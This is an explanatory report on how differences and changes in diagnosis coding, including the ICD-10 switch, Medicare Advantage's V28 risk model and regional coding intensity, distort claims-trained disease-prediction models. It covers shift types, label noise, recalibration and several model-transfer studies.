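Coding can also change from year to year within the same hospital and insurer. The most abrupt change in American records came on October 1, 2015, when providers switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and the number of diagnosis codes rose from roughly 14,000 to about 70,000. If a model uses three years of history for a patient seen in 2017, its input includes codes from both systems. Developers usually translate the old codes into new ones, but many have no exact equivalent, so a disease can appear to become rarer or more common on the day of the switch.

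Smaller revisions cause similar problems. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* applied V28's disease categories to claims from 2022, which required matching older dementia codes by hand. The researchers suspected that they had missed some milder cases, which would have made dementia look more expensive than it is.

V28 caused a different kind of break because it changed what codes are worth rather than what they mean. CMS rebuilt the model's disease categories around ICD-10, as American Action Forum's *Risk Adjustment and Coding in Medicare Advantage* explains, and dropped about 2,000 codes that it considered easy to overuse. One was angina, or chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart. MedPAC had found that the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts reported angina 2.5 times as often as fee-for-service Medicare. CMS also gave diabetes the same weight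 with or without complications, because private plans coded complicated diabetes far more often than fee-for-service Medicare and uncomplicated diabetes less often.

The effect on risk scores was large. In 2024, the same people with the same diagnoses were 18% above fee-for-service levels under the old model and 9% above under V28. MedPAC (2026) also grouped insurers by how heavily they coded under the old model, V24:

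| Coding intensity under V24 | Average change under V28 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Below −10% | +0.3 |
| −10% to 0% | −1.6 |
| 0% to 5% | −7.9 |
| 5% to 10% | −5.0 |
| 10% to 15% | −5.5 |
| 15% to 20% | −8.5 |
| 20% to 25% | −11.5 |
| Above 25% | −23.3 |

V28 reduced scores most for the heaviest coders, as CMS intended, but it also substantially reduced scores for some insurers that had coded almost like traditional Medicare. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* found the same unevenness when it applied V28 to 2021 data, where the model would have lowered scores by 5.8% on average. Judged by risk scores, private-plan members would appear to get healthier between 2023 and 2026, mostly because the scoring formula changed.

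A diagnostic model doesn't use payment weights, so V28 has no immediate effect on it. V28 would affect it later if insurers stopped searching for conditions that no longer raise their payments and searched harder for those that do. Codes for angina might then become rarer in private-plan records while angina itself stays just as common.

Starting in January 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) excludes from risk scores diagnoses from audio-only visits and from *unlinked* chart reviews, which the insurer hasn't tied to a particular visit or service. Unlinked chart reviews still count for people who switch from one private insurer to another, presumably because the new insurer has no record of the original visit to link to.

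The rule may remove fewer codes than it appears to. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, notes that unlinked chart reviews raised average private-plan scores by 1.8% as of 2021, and that insurers can recapture some of those diagnoses by having them recorded at a visit. In estimating the savings, CMS appears to have assumed that insurers will recapture only a small fraction. If Fiedler is right to doubt this, most of the codes will stay in the data but will look as if they came from ordinary care, and a developer will find it harder to tell which diagnoses came from a chart review.

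AI tools could change coding without any new rule. KFF notes that some chart reviews already use them. Software can search thousands of records for unbilled conditions at little cost, and other software drafts a doctor's notes from the recorded conversation and can mention conditions that a busy doctor would have left out. Both make thorough recording cheaper, so they will probably lead to more codes. The estimates for chart reviews don't separate software's findings from people's, so they can't show how much AI has added. Such a change is also hard to detect because clinics adopt software at different times, whereas a new coding system starts everywhere on a known date. A developer who sees heart-failure codes rise in one city may not know that the local clinics have just bought a note-writing tool.

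### One deduction for every private plan

Medicare's payment model, V28, is itself trained on claims data and used under a known distribution shift. CMS fitted it on people in traditional (fee-for-service) Medicare, using diagnoses from 2018 to predict spending in 2019, and will keep using it for private-plan members through 2027. This use is accurate only if private-plan members are as sick as people in traditional Medicare with the same codes. CMS knows that they are not, on average, and corrects for the difference with two constants.

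The first adjustment, the divisor that keeps the average score at 1, deals with changes over time. It is 1.079 for 2027, up from 1.067 in KFF's example for 2026. The second is a deduction that began at 3.41% in 2010. Congress set a minimum of about 4.9% for 2014, which reached 5.9% in 2018. CMS may deduct more than the minimum but never has. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, quotes a 2025 CMS statement that the minimum was sufficient. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* concludes that it is insufficient, because the policies CMS proposed for 2027 would narrow the gap by only 2.4 percentage points, less than MedPAC thinks is left.

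A larger deduction could make the average right. MedPAC calculates that CMS would have needed to take off 12.8% in 2024. But no single deduction can be right for plans that code differently. Here are four invented plans whose members are all of average health, so that every score should be 1:

| Coding above fee-for-service level | Score after a 5.9% deduction | Score after a 12.8% deduction |
|---|---|---|
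| 0% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 6.3% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 14.7% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.18 | 1.09 |

With the larger deduction, the plan that codes like traditional Medicare loses 13% of its proper payment, and the plan that codes most intensively still gets 9% too much. MedPAC therefore prefers a policy that deducts more from the plans that code most intensively.

Even a separate percentage deduction for each plan would leave errors in its members' scores. Suppose two women in the same plan have the same diseases, but only one had a home assessment, which added a diagnosis to her record. The deduction lowers both scores but leaves the assessed woman's higher. It can't correct the ranking of patients within a plan, just as halving every score doesn't change a model's AUROC. It also treats all diseases alike, although private plans report obesity almost twice as often as fee-for-service Medicare and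 uncomplicated diabetes less often. A developer who lowered a diagnostic model's predictions by the same percentage for all private-plan members would make the same mistakes.

CMS goes further with its separate model for drug costs, which it has refitted for 2027 on diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, with different weights for private plans that include drug coverage and for stand-alone drug plans. The law allows for a similar change to the main model, because the 5.9% minimum applies only until CMS bases its risk adjustment on private plans' own data. MedPAC still considers those data incomplete.

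*Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* estimated the risk-adjustment weights from private-plan records instead of fee-for-service claims, which lowered the average member's score from 1.03 to 0.94, or 8.9%. The median fell by 12.3% and the score at the 75th percentile by 9.9%, so a uniform cut of 8.9% would have been too small for many members with mid-range scores. Not all of the fall reflects coding, because private plans also restrict care and attract people who cost less than expected from their diagnoses. The new weights would still be the same for every private plan, so an insurer that codes heavily would keep its advantage over one that doesn't.

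## What kind of distribution shift coding differences cause

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change and which stay the same, because that determines the right remedy. Coding differences don't fit any of the standard types, so a remedy designed for one of them can make a claims-trained model worse.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as age and past diagnoses, and Y for its label. P(X) is how common each set of inputs is in a region, and P(Y) is how common the label is. P(Y | X) is the chance of the label for a person with given inputs, which the model is trained to estimate. P(X | Y) is how common each set of inputs is among people with the label, or among people without it.

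- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The new region has more 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with a given history is as likely to have heart failure as before.
- *Prevalence shift*, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Heart failure is more common in the new region, but the people who have it are of the same ages and have the same symptoms and other diseases.
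- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Patients have the same inputs as before, but doctors use a wider definition of heart failure.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines covariate and prevalence shift this way. The term "concept shift" is used less consistently. *Shift Happens* (2021) reserves it for cases where P(X) or P(Y) is unchanged, while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) applies it to any change in P(Y | X), such as one caused by new diagnostic criteria.

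Under covariate shift, a good model's predictions stay correct as long as its training data included enough people like the new patients. Prevalence shift makes the predictions wrong, but Bayes' theorem gives a simple correction, which is to multiply the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new odds of the label to the old. If heart failure falls from 20% of patients to 10%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, so a prediction of 50% becomes 31%. Concept shift has no such formula because, as *Shift Happens* puts it, the relationship between inputs and label has changed in an unknown way.

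### The same patients with different records

None of these definitions distinguishes a patient from her record. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) make a similar distinction for scans, treating the patient's real anatomy as an unobserved variable and the scan as an imperfect measurement of it. They call a change in the measurement, for example from a different scanner, *acquisition shift*, and a change in how people label the same scan *annotation shift*.

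In claims data, the patient's real diseases are unobserved, her past codes are a measurement of them, and the code used as the label is someone's judgment about one of them. A difference in coding intensity therefore changes both how the inputs are measured and how the label is assigned, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift and annotation shift. The same doctors and coders are often responsible for both.

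Coding differences count as concept shift in the broad sense, but so do most prevalence shifts, so that name gives little guidance on what to do. They don't fit the narrower categories. Suppose two regions have identical residents, but doctors in one record fewer conditions of every kind, including heart failure. Records there are shorter, so P(X) differs, which rules out concept shift in the narrow sense. P(Y | X) generally differs too, which rules out covariate shift. People with a heart-failure code also have fewer other codes there, so P(X | Y) differs, which rules out prevalence shift.

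Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, analyse the part of the problem that concerns inputs. They found that one healthcare provider's records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received one. Many people had presumably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without anyone telling the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

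Claims data don't mark which entries are missing, so a missing entry looks the same as a negative one. Zhou and colleagues prove that when data do mark missing entries, a change in missingness is a form of covariate shift, at least if it doesn't depend on unrecorded facts. Without the marks, it is neither covariate shift nor prevalence shift, and a linear model moved to the new setting can do worse than guessing the average for everyone. The analysis assumes that labels are complete and entries go missing at random. Claims violate both assumptions, so their problem is harder than the one in the paper.

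If only the labels changed, a developer might be able to tell from the data that coding had changed and not disease. The new region's patients would look the same on paper but receive fewer heart-failure codes, whereas a real fall in heart failure should also reduce codes for breathlessness and swollen legs. But low coding intensity removes those codes too, which makes the population look healthier. A related problem arises even in the simpler setting of estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data, where *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, no amount of data can distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. To tell whether coding or disease has changed, a developer needs information from outside the data, such as knowledge of how local doctors work.

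### From the chance of disease to the chance of a code

A model trained on codes learns P(code | inputs), while a doctor usually wants P(disease | inputs). Sensitivity and specificity connect the two just as they connect a region's coded rate to its prevalence. If they are the same for everyone, whatever their inputs, then among people with given inputs x

P(code | x) = sensitivity × P(disease | x) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P(disease | x))

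and collecting the terms gives

P(code | x) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × P(disease | x) + (1 − specificity)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same result, writing it in terms of the two error rates.

The last line describes a straight line with a slope below 1 and a floor above 0. Gianattasio and colleagues found that dementia codes had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%, which give a slope of 0.47 and a floor of 0.03. Someone with a 60% chance of dementia then has a 31% chance of a code, and someone with a 2% chance of dementia has a 4% chance. Even a model that predicts codes perfectly would give risks that are too low for anyone whose chance of dementia is above about 6% and too high for anyone below that.

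### When patients keep their ranking

As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the line slopes upwards, so sorting patients by their chance of a code gives the same order as sorting them by their chance of disease. If the two add up to exactly 1, the line is flat and the code carries no information. Below 1 the order reverses, but no ordinary diagnosis code is that bad. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that the best possible ranking for the faulty labels is also the best for the true ones. However, a model needs more labels to learn the order well when the labels are poor.

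Missing codes can leave a model's ranking almost unchanged, which helps developers who only need a ranked list but makes the AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, a poor way to detect undercoding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a model ranks a sick person above a healthy one 85% of the time. Suppose also that doctors code 80 of the 100, miss the other 20 at random, and code nobody who is healthy. Measured against the codes, the model's AUROC is 0.84. If doctors code only 50, half the cases are missing from the labels, but the AUROC is still 0.83. The 950 people without a code are then 900 healthy people, whom a coded patient outranks 85% of the time, and 50 sick people, whom a coded patient outranks half the time.

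All of this depends on sensitivity being the same for every patient. It usually isn't, because people who see doctors often have more chances to get a diagnosis. Consider two women, neither of whom ever gets a false code:

| | Sees a doctor once a year | Sees a doctor every month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease | 40% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a code | 16% | 20% |

If a model's inputs include how often each woman visits a doctor, it will learn to rank the healthier one higher, which is correct when judged against the codes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the two error rates vary with the inputs instead of being fixed. Ranking patients by their chance of being coded then matches ranking them by true risk only under further conditions, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent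 Corruption* (2016) works out one set of them. When there are no false codes, it is enough that riskier patients are at least as likely as others to have their disease coded. This is often true, since doctors look hardest where they expect to find something. The patients who may be ranked wrongly are those at high risk who rarely see doctors and those at low risk who see them often.

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied kidney disease diagnosis among 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. The odds of having a urine test for kidney damage in a given six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for those without it. The researchers estimated that, by the end of five years, doctors had diagnosed 80% of the kidney disease in people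 with diabetes, but only 58% of it overall. A model that did not adjust for this difference in testing gave diabetes too much weight, because diabetes both damages kidneys and makes testing more likely. In that model, diabetes roughly doubled the odds of a kidney diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for testing, it multiplied them by about 1.5. The exact sizes of these estimates are uncertain because they rest on a statistical model of undiagnosed disease, not on tests of everyone.

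Training on many regions doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the model will learn and reproduce each region's coding habits if the inputs reveal where a patient lives. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this on medical images by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where the images revealed little about a patient's group, because the model could apply the correct pattern learned from the other group. The more clearly the images revealed the group, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

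Leaving region out of the inputs may not help much, since visit counts and record length can reveal it. In the kidney study, a model without sex, ethnicity or deprivation underpredicted risk for people without diabetes exactly as much as a model with those inputs. The smaller model still included diabetes, the main influence on testing.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, ask when unequal testing makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. Their groups can be defined by hospital location, and untested patients count as healthy, much as people without a code do in claims. If two groups have the same inputs and the same risks, undertesting one of them causes no gap in ranking accuracy. If their inputs differ, undertesting the lower-risk group still causes no gap under the paper's rather strict assumptions, but undertesting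 the higher-risk group can. A poor rural region with more disease and fewer specialists, as Wing and colleagues suspect Central Appalachia is, would be an undertested, higher-risk group.

### One patient in two regions

Coding differences change the inputs and labels in claims data together, and errors in one can hide errors in the other. For example, a patient might have three chronic conditions that each add 10 percentage points to her risk of another, undiagnosed disease, giving her a true risk of 30%. In this example, nobody without the disease ever gets a code for it.

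In Region A, doctors record all three of her conditions, and 80% of people with the disease get a code for it, so patients like her have a 24% chance of being coded for it. A model trained there learns to add 0.08 for each recorded condition and gives her a score of 0.24, which matches her chance of being coded but is somewhat lower than her chance of having the disease.

She would be just as ill in Region B, but doctors there code only 50% of cases, and only two of her conditions are on record. Her predicted risk is 0.16, about half her true risk. The local coded rate among patients like her is 15%, so a developer who checks the model against local claims will find it almost perfectly calibrated. The two figures agree because the condition missing from her record lowers the prediction by nearly the same amount as missing diagnoses lower the coded rate.

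Now suppose doctors in Region B record all three conditions but still miss half the cases. The model again gives her 0.24, but the local coded rate is still 15%, so the model seems to overpredict badly. The usual remedy is to *recalibrate* it, which means rescaling its scores to match local outcomes, and this lowers her score to 0.15.

| | Region A | Region B, two conditions on record | Region B, three conditions on record |
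|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of disease | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a code | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Model's score | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Score after local recalibration | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A clinic might invite everyone with a score of 0.20 or more for a scan. In Region A, a patient with three conditions gets an invitation. In Region B, she gets none if any of the three is missing from her record. If all three are recorded, she gets one only until somebody recalibrates the model. After that, each recorded condition adds 0.05 to the score, so a patient needs four of them to reach the threshold, which corresponds to a true risk of 40% instead of 30%.

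Of 1,000 patients like her in either region, 300 have the disease. Doctors in Region A would find and code 240 of them without the model's help, leaving 60 for the scans to catch. Region B's doctors would miss 150, so alerts could do more good there, but the recalibrated model sends none of these people for a scan.

The model could still rank patients correctly within Region B if everyone's record were incomplete to the same degree, but combining the regions would put some patients in the wrong order. Someone in Region B with four conditions, two of them recorded, has a true risk of 40% and a score of 16%, so an insurer working down a single list would reach the woman in Region A first. A separate AUROC for each region can't reveal this error. To detect it, Chang and colleagues use a version of the AUROC that compares sick people from one group with healthy people from the other.

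Perfect labels wouldn't fully fix the model either. Suppose researchers scanned everyone in Region A and retrained the model on the results, so that it added 10 percentage points per recorded condition. It would be right in Region A, but if one of the Region B patient's conditions were missing from her record, it would give her 20%, still well below 30%.

### Why local recalibration can mislead

Recalibration is a sensible default when disease rates really differ. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains why changes in the mix of patients affect diagnostic and prognostic models differently. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, so when the disease becomes more or less common, the model keeps its ranking but loses its calibration. A prognostic model predicts later effects from their causes, and a change in the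 mix of patients affects its ranking performance instead of its calibration. In a review of 1,382 models, ranking performance on new data did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones.

A diagnostic model can keep its AUROC but lose its calibration in a new region either because the disease is rarer there or because the codes are less sensitive, as the example with 1,000 people shows. A developer who sees this pattern could reasonably conclude that the disease is rarer and rescale the scores, even when coding is the cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that recalibrating for a change in prevalence assumes that no other kind of shift is present, and that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence would. Regional coding differences are a clear case of this problem because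 the developer uses the region's codes to estimate prevalence.

Recalibrating a model to local codes improves its estimate of disease only where those codes are closer to the truth than the model already is. If the model had been trained on data from a version of Region B with complete inputs, for example, it would give the patient 0.15, and recalibrating it in Region A would raise her score to 0.24, which is closer to the truth.

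More coding does not necessarily make claims more accurate. If a region's coding has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a patient with a 30% risk of disease has a 34% chance of receiving a code, which is a small error. A patient with a 2% risk has a 12% chance, about six times the true risk. A model recalibrated there would look accurate on local claims but greatly overstate the risk for healthy people. Developers can't use the mover studies to determine whether a region's heavier coding is more accurate, because that requires a measure of disease that doesn't depend on local coding.

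### Disease or code as the target

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the model is for. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that the inputs and the label in health data are typically both measured imperfectly. A model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify mistakes in human judgment.

In claims data, the error comes from the label. A model trained on heart-failure codes learns to predict who gets through every step from symptom to claim, not only who has the disease. For example, regular cancer screening might raise someone's predicted chance of heart failure because people who attend screening also see doctors often, even though screening does nothing to the heart. Chang and colleagues describe how the error could grow. If clinics test fewer of the people the model scores low, those people receive fewer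 diagnoses, and a later model trained on the new records scores them even lower.

How much these coding differences harm a model has to be measured. The argument that they do harm is strongest where a patient's chance of being diagnosed depends on the model's inputs, as it does for kidney disease and diabetes. Cases missed at random don't change how the model ranks patients by risk.

For some purposes, though, the code is the right target. An insurer forecasting its risk-adjusted revenue from Region B needs to know that 15% of such patients will get the code, and so does a heart clinic deciding how many appointments to offer to newly diagnosed patients. The 30% who have the disease would be the wrong number for both, and local recalibration would be the right thing to do. Castro and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained on scans that radiologists outlined by hand learns to imitate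 the radiologists, not to find the true anatomy. This is a fault only if the model is meant to find the true anatomy.

Problems arise when someone treats a forecast of codes or costs as a measure of illness. Mullainathan (2021) describes an algorithm that health systems had applied to more than a hundred million people to choose patients with many chronic conditions for extra help. It predicted the use of care well, but it was the wrong basis for deciding who needed help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them for the same degree of illness.

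Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose predicting the chance that a patient would get a diagnosis if doctors tested her as often as they test a well-monitored reference group. This target falls between predicting the code and predicting the disease. With Region A as the reference, the patient's score would be 0.24 in both regions. Scores would then be comparable across regions, and a developer wouldn't have to know how much disease goes undiagnosed.

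But somebody has to choose the reference, and any errors in it carry over into the scores. Region A still misses a fifth of cases, and a region that tests heavily may also diagnose people who aren't ill. For dementia, it is unclear which regions' diagnosis rates are right, so the result would depend largely on the choice of reference. Diseases that come in degrees, such as kidney injury, aren't perfectly fixed targets either.

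A programme that looks for missed disease needs to find people who are ill and whom doctors won't otherwise diagnose, and none of these targets identifies that group. The patient in Region B is the more urgent one to invite, with a 15% chance of having the disease and going undiagnosed, compared with 6% for the patient in Region A. Training on codes instead rewards a model for predicting which people doctors were going to diagnose anyway.

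## What happens when models are moved between coding systems

A direct test would run a claims-trained diagnostic model in many regions and compare its accuracy between those where doctors code heavily and those where they code lightly. A brief search of PubMed and a large preprint archive found no such study, although it could have missed one. Spoto and colleagues come closest, warning that models developed in large urban academic centres may do worse elsewhere. They suggest that an Alzheimer's code may follow a specialist's evaluation in Florida but reflect uncertainty or billing in rural Montana, though they didn't check this against patients' charts or run a model in either state. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) simulates heavier coding, but for the diagnoses in Medicare's payment model.

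The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from models that researchers moved to another country, another part of the same country or a later year. Coding probably differed in most of these cases, but so did many other things.

### From Denmark to US veterans

The largest measured drop in performance was in a model that uses a person's diagnosis codes up to a given date to estimate their risk of pancreatic cancer within the next three years. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained it on the hospital diagnoses, and their dates, of 6.2 million Danes, about 24,000 of whom developed the disease.

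The researchers then ran the same model on the records of about 3 million patients of Veterans Affairs (VA), the US health system for military veterans. They translated the codes from one system to the other but changed nothing else. Finally, they trained a model from scratch on the VA records.

| Model trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Relative risk in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danes | Danes | 0.879 | 105 |
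| Danes | US veterans | 0.710 | 57 |
| US veterans | US veterans | 0.775 | 80 |

The last column shows how many times more often cancer occurred among the 1,000 highest-scoring people in a million than among people picked at random.

The Danish model's performance dropped from 0.879 to 0.710 when it was applied to veterans. A model trained on veterans reached 0.775, so using the Danish model instead of a local one accounts for only 0.065 of the drop, a little over a third.

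Much of the rest probably arose because the task was harder among veterans. The Danish data cover the whole population, including young people, who almost never get this cancer and are easy to rank as low risk. The veterans are all adults, and 86% are men, so age and sex are less useful for predicting who will get it. The veterans' model was also trained on only about a sixth as many cancer cases. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, later trained a similar model on about five times as many cases among veterans. When both teams left out diagnoses from the three months before the cancer was found, the AUROC was 0.789 with the larger dataset and 0.76 with the smaller one. The two teams used different test patients, so this is only a rough sign that more cases helped.

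The Danes had a median of 22 codes over 23 years, about one a year, and the veterans had a median of 188 over 12 years, about sixteen a year. Coding intensity may explain only a little of this difference. The Danish register covers hospitals but not family doctors, while the VA's records include primary care, where someone with diabetes can receive the same code at every visit. A model trained in Denmark has learned that a code for stomach pain means a hospital visit, but in the VA the same code may come from a routine appointment.

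Codes for pancreatic cancer also differed in reliability. Among the Danish cases identified by code, 88% were also in the national cancer registry. Only 32.4% of the veterans with a pancreatic cancer code were in the VA's registry. Placido and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including errors, codes entered for a screening visit or a past cancer, and cancers treated outside the VA. Some of the unregistered veterans therefore did have the disease. The comparison also makes the Danish codes look somewhat more reliable than they were, because the team had first removed diagnoses marked as temporary or as reasons for referral. Even so, a developer who treated the two codes as equivalent labels would have been seriously mistaken. Zheng and colleagues estimated that nearly half of their cancer labels would have been false if they had relied on codes alone.

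Both teams avoided this by counting a veteran as a case only if the code and the registry agreed, and dropping patients for whom the two disagreed. The AUROC of 0.710 therefore measures how well the Danish model finds real cancers rather than how well it predicts American codes. False labels among the veterans explain little of the drop in performance. A developer who could test only against codes would have obtained a different figure.

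The results don't show how much of the loss comes from coding. Placido and colleagues suggest that doctors in the two systems report codes with different frequency, that patients differ in how readily they seek care, that billing affects American records, and that veterans join and leave the VA. Translating codes may also have lost information, since the veterans' records span the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Retraining adapts a model to all of these differences, so coding could account for most of the 0.065 or hardly any of it. Coding could also account for part of what retraining didn't recover, because even a local model learns less from less reliable codes. A test on the veterans' hospital diagnoses alone would have removed much of the difference in coverage and given a better idea of coding's effect.

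Although its AUROC was lower, the Danish model identified a group of veterans with 57 times the usual risk. Placido and colleagues conclude that health systems that differ substantially need their own models for the best results, but that a model trained elsewhere may still be useful to a system too small to train its own. Neither of their two measures tests calibration.

### From Britain to Denmark

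*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes a broader model, Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. The researchers trained it on 0.4 million UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters. They report that it is about as accurate as existing models for single diseases. That finding doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost in Denmark, so it can't be compared with the pancreatic cancer result.

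Any loss here would also have mixed causes, because UK Biobank participants are volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the general population. An average over 1,000 diseases could also hide large problems with a few of them, because coding gaps can vary as much between diseases as they did between Toronto and Stanford.

### Held-out regions within one country

Moving a model within one country removes some of these complications. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over five years. They trained the models on patients in most of England and tested them on three northern regions with 23% of the patients.

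The team compared BEHRT, a deep-learning model that processes a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures in order, with simpler models that use a short list of risk factors chosen by experts. These included QRISK3, a standard British risk score, which the team refitted to its own data. The table shows the AUROC for test patients from the same regions as the training patients, then for those from the held-out regions.

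| Model | Heart failure | Stroke | Coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHRT | 0.954 → 0.909 | 0.957 → 0.932 | 0.951 → 0.929 |
| QRISK3 | 0.895 → 0.883 | 0.874 → 0.865 | 0.838 → 0.830 |

BEHRT lost between 0.022 and 0.044, while none of the simpler models lost more than 0.014. We would expect this if a model that uses thousands of codes depends more on local recording habits than one that uses age, blood pressure and smoking. But BEHRT also had more accuracy to lose, and it could have learned local patterns of disease or treatment unrelated to coding. Li and colleagues chose the regions for their differences in wealth, not in coding. BEHRT still ranked patients best in the new regions, so its larger loss wasn't a reason to prefer QRISK3.

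The AUROCs above 0.95 may be too optimistic because the study excluded everyone whose records ended within five years without the disease, about two thirds of the otherwise eligible patients. The same exclusion applied in the held-out regions, so it probably affects the AUROCs more than the size of the losses.

Two other studies found similarly small drops in performance. In *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning*, from 2018, the AUROC fell by less than 2% on average in regions left out of training, and the best model stayed well calibrated. *Survival analysis of localized prostate cancer with deep learning* left each of four US regions out of training in turn and found that models for veterans transferred well, though they predicted one two-year outcome less well in the Midwest. Neither study's models predict a new diagnosis. The VA is a single health system, so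 its coding may vary less between regions than Medicare's does.

These results suggest that moving a model within a country usually reduces its ranking accuracy much less than the move from Denmark to the VA did. However, none of the three studies sorted regions by coding intensity, and the English studies provide little evidence about places where diagnoses affect payment as they do in Medicare Advantage.

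### One insurer from year to year

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used data closer to those of a claims-trained diagnostic model. The records covered more than 1.6 million people and came from Independence Blue Cross, an insurer whose members mostly live in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The models used the past 30 days of a patient's record to predict whether each of 242 outcomes would occur in the next three months. The outcomes were 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure.

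Predicting one outcome in one year counted as a task, and the team examined 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020. For each one, they did the following:

1. They trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's.
2. They ran both models on current patients whom neither had seen.
3. They counted the task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant, after correcting for the large number of tests.

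This is the same comparison as the one between the Danish model and the local model on veterans. It measures whether an old model does worse than a new one on the same patients, so a task that has only become harder isn't mistaken for a shifted one. Ji and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of checking whether the old model's AUROC had fallen since the year before. That method found only 37 of the 98 shifted tasks and flagged 35 others that didn't meet their definition of a shift. For colonoscopy, the 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still.

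The 98 shifted tasks were 9.7% of the total, and 62 were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 36 in earlier years, 32 involved laboratory results, so at most four involved a diagnosis or procedure. Ordinary year-to-year changes therefore seldom made a diagnostic model noticeably worse at ranking patients. This is mildly reassuring, but the insurer and its territory stayed the same, one year is a short time, and the AUROC is poor at detecting undercoding.

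Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients in whom the old model did worse, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. This figure is hard to interpret because the search could use the outcome to define the group. Suppose two models differ only by chance, and the newer one gives a man a risk of 12% instead of 10%. The newer model looks better only if he later becomes ill. By grouping ill patients whose scores rose with healthy patients whose scores fell, a search can favour the newer model even if nothing in medicine has changed. Testing the group on new patients doesn't fully prevent this, because the same rule selects the same kind of people. The result shows that overall accuracy can hide local failures, but 93.0% probably overstates how common they are.

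One of the shifts came purely from a change in how results were recorded. Laboratories use a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and between 2017 and 2018 many laboratories serving the insurer's members switched to a newer one. Results from the two formulas had different names in the data, so a model trained in 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong. Ji and colleagues merged six such outcomes into one, and the old and new models then both reached an AUROC of about 0.91. The repair was easy once they knew the cause, but finding the cause required someone to look at how laboratories reported the test.

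Patients visited doctors less often in 2020 because of the pandemic, and claims for common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure fell. Prescriptions for the main drugs that treat them rose, so the fall in claims evidently reflected fewer visits rather than less disease. Researchers tried to adapt older models by using inputs that had changed less and by filling in missing ones, but neither approach worked.

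Other shifts came from changes in care or in what the insurer's claims recorded about it. In 2019, for instance, the share of heart-failure patients who received a hospital consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share among all patients fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. Heart failure now predicted consultations much less strongly, and simply rescaling every score couldn't correct for that.

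All of these tests compare a model's predictions with the current year's records, so a new model that reproduces new coding errors can make a more accurate old model look out of date.

### Larger models and a few local examples

Since 2025, researchers have trained much larger models on claims and health records. They first *pretrain* a model to predict missing or upcoming codes in millions of histories, which requires no separate labels, and then *fine-tune* it on patients labelled for a particular disease. A model trained on more kinds of records might perform better on a new coding system, but most published tests don't measure this.

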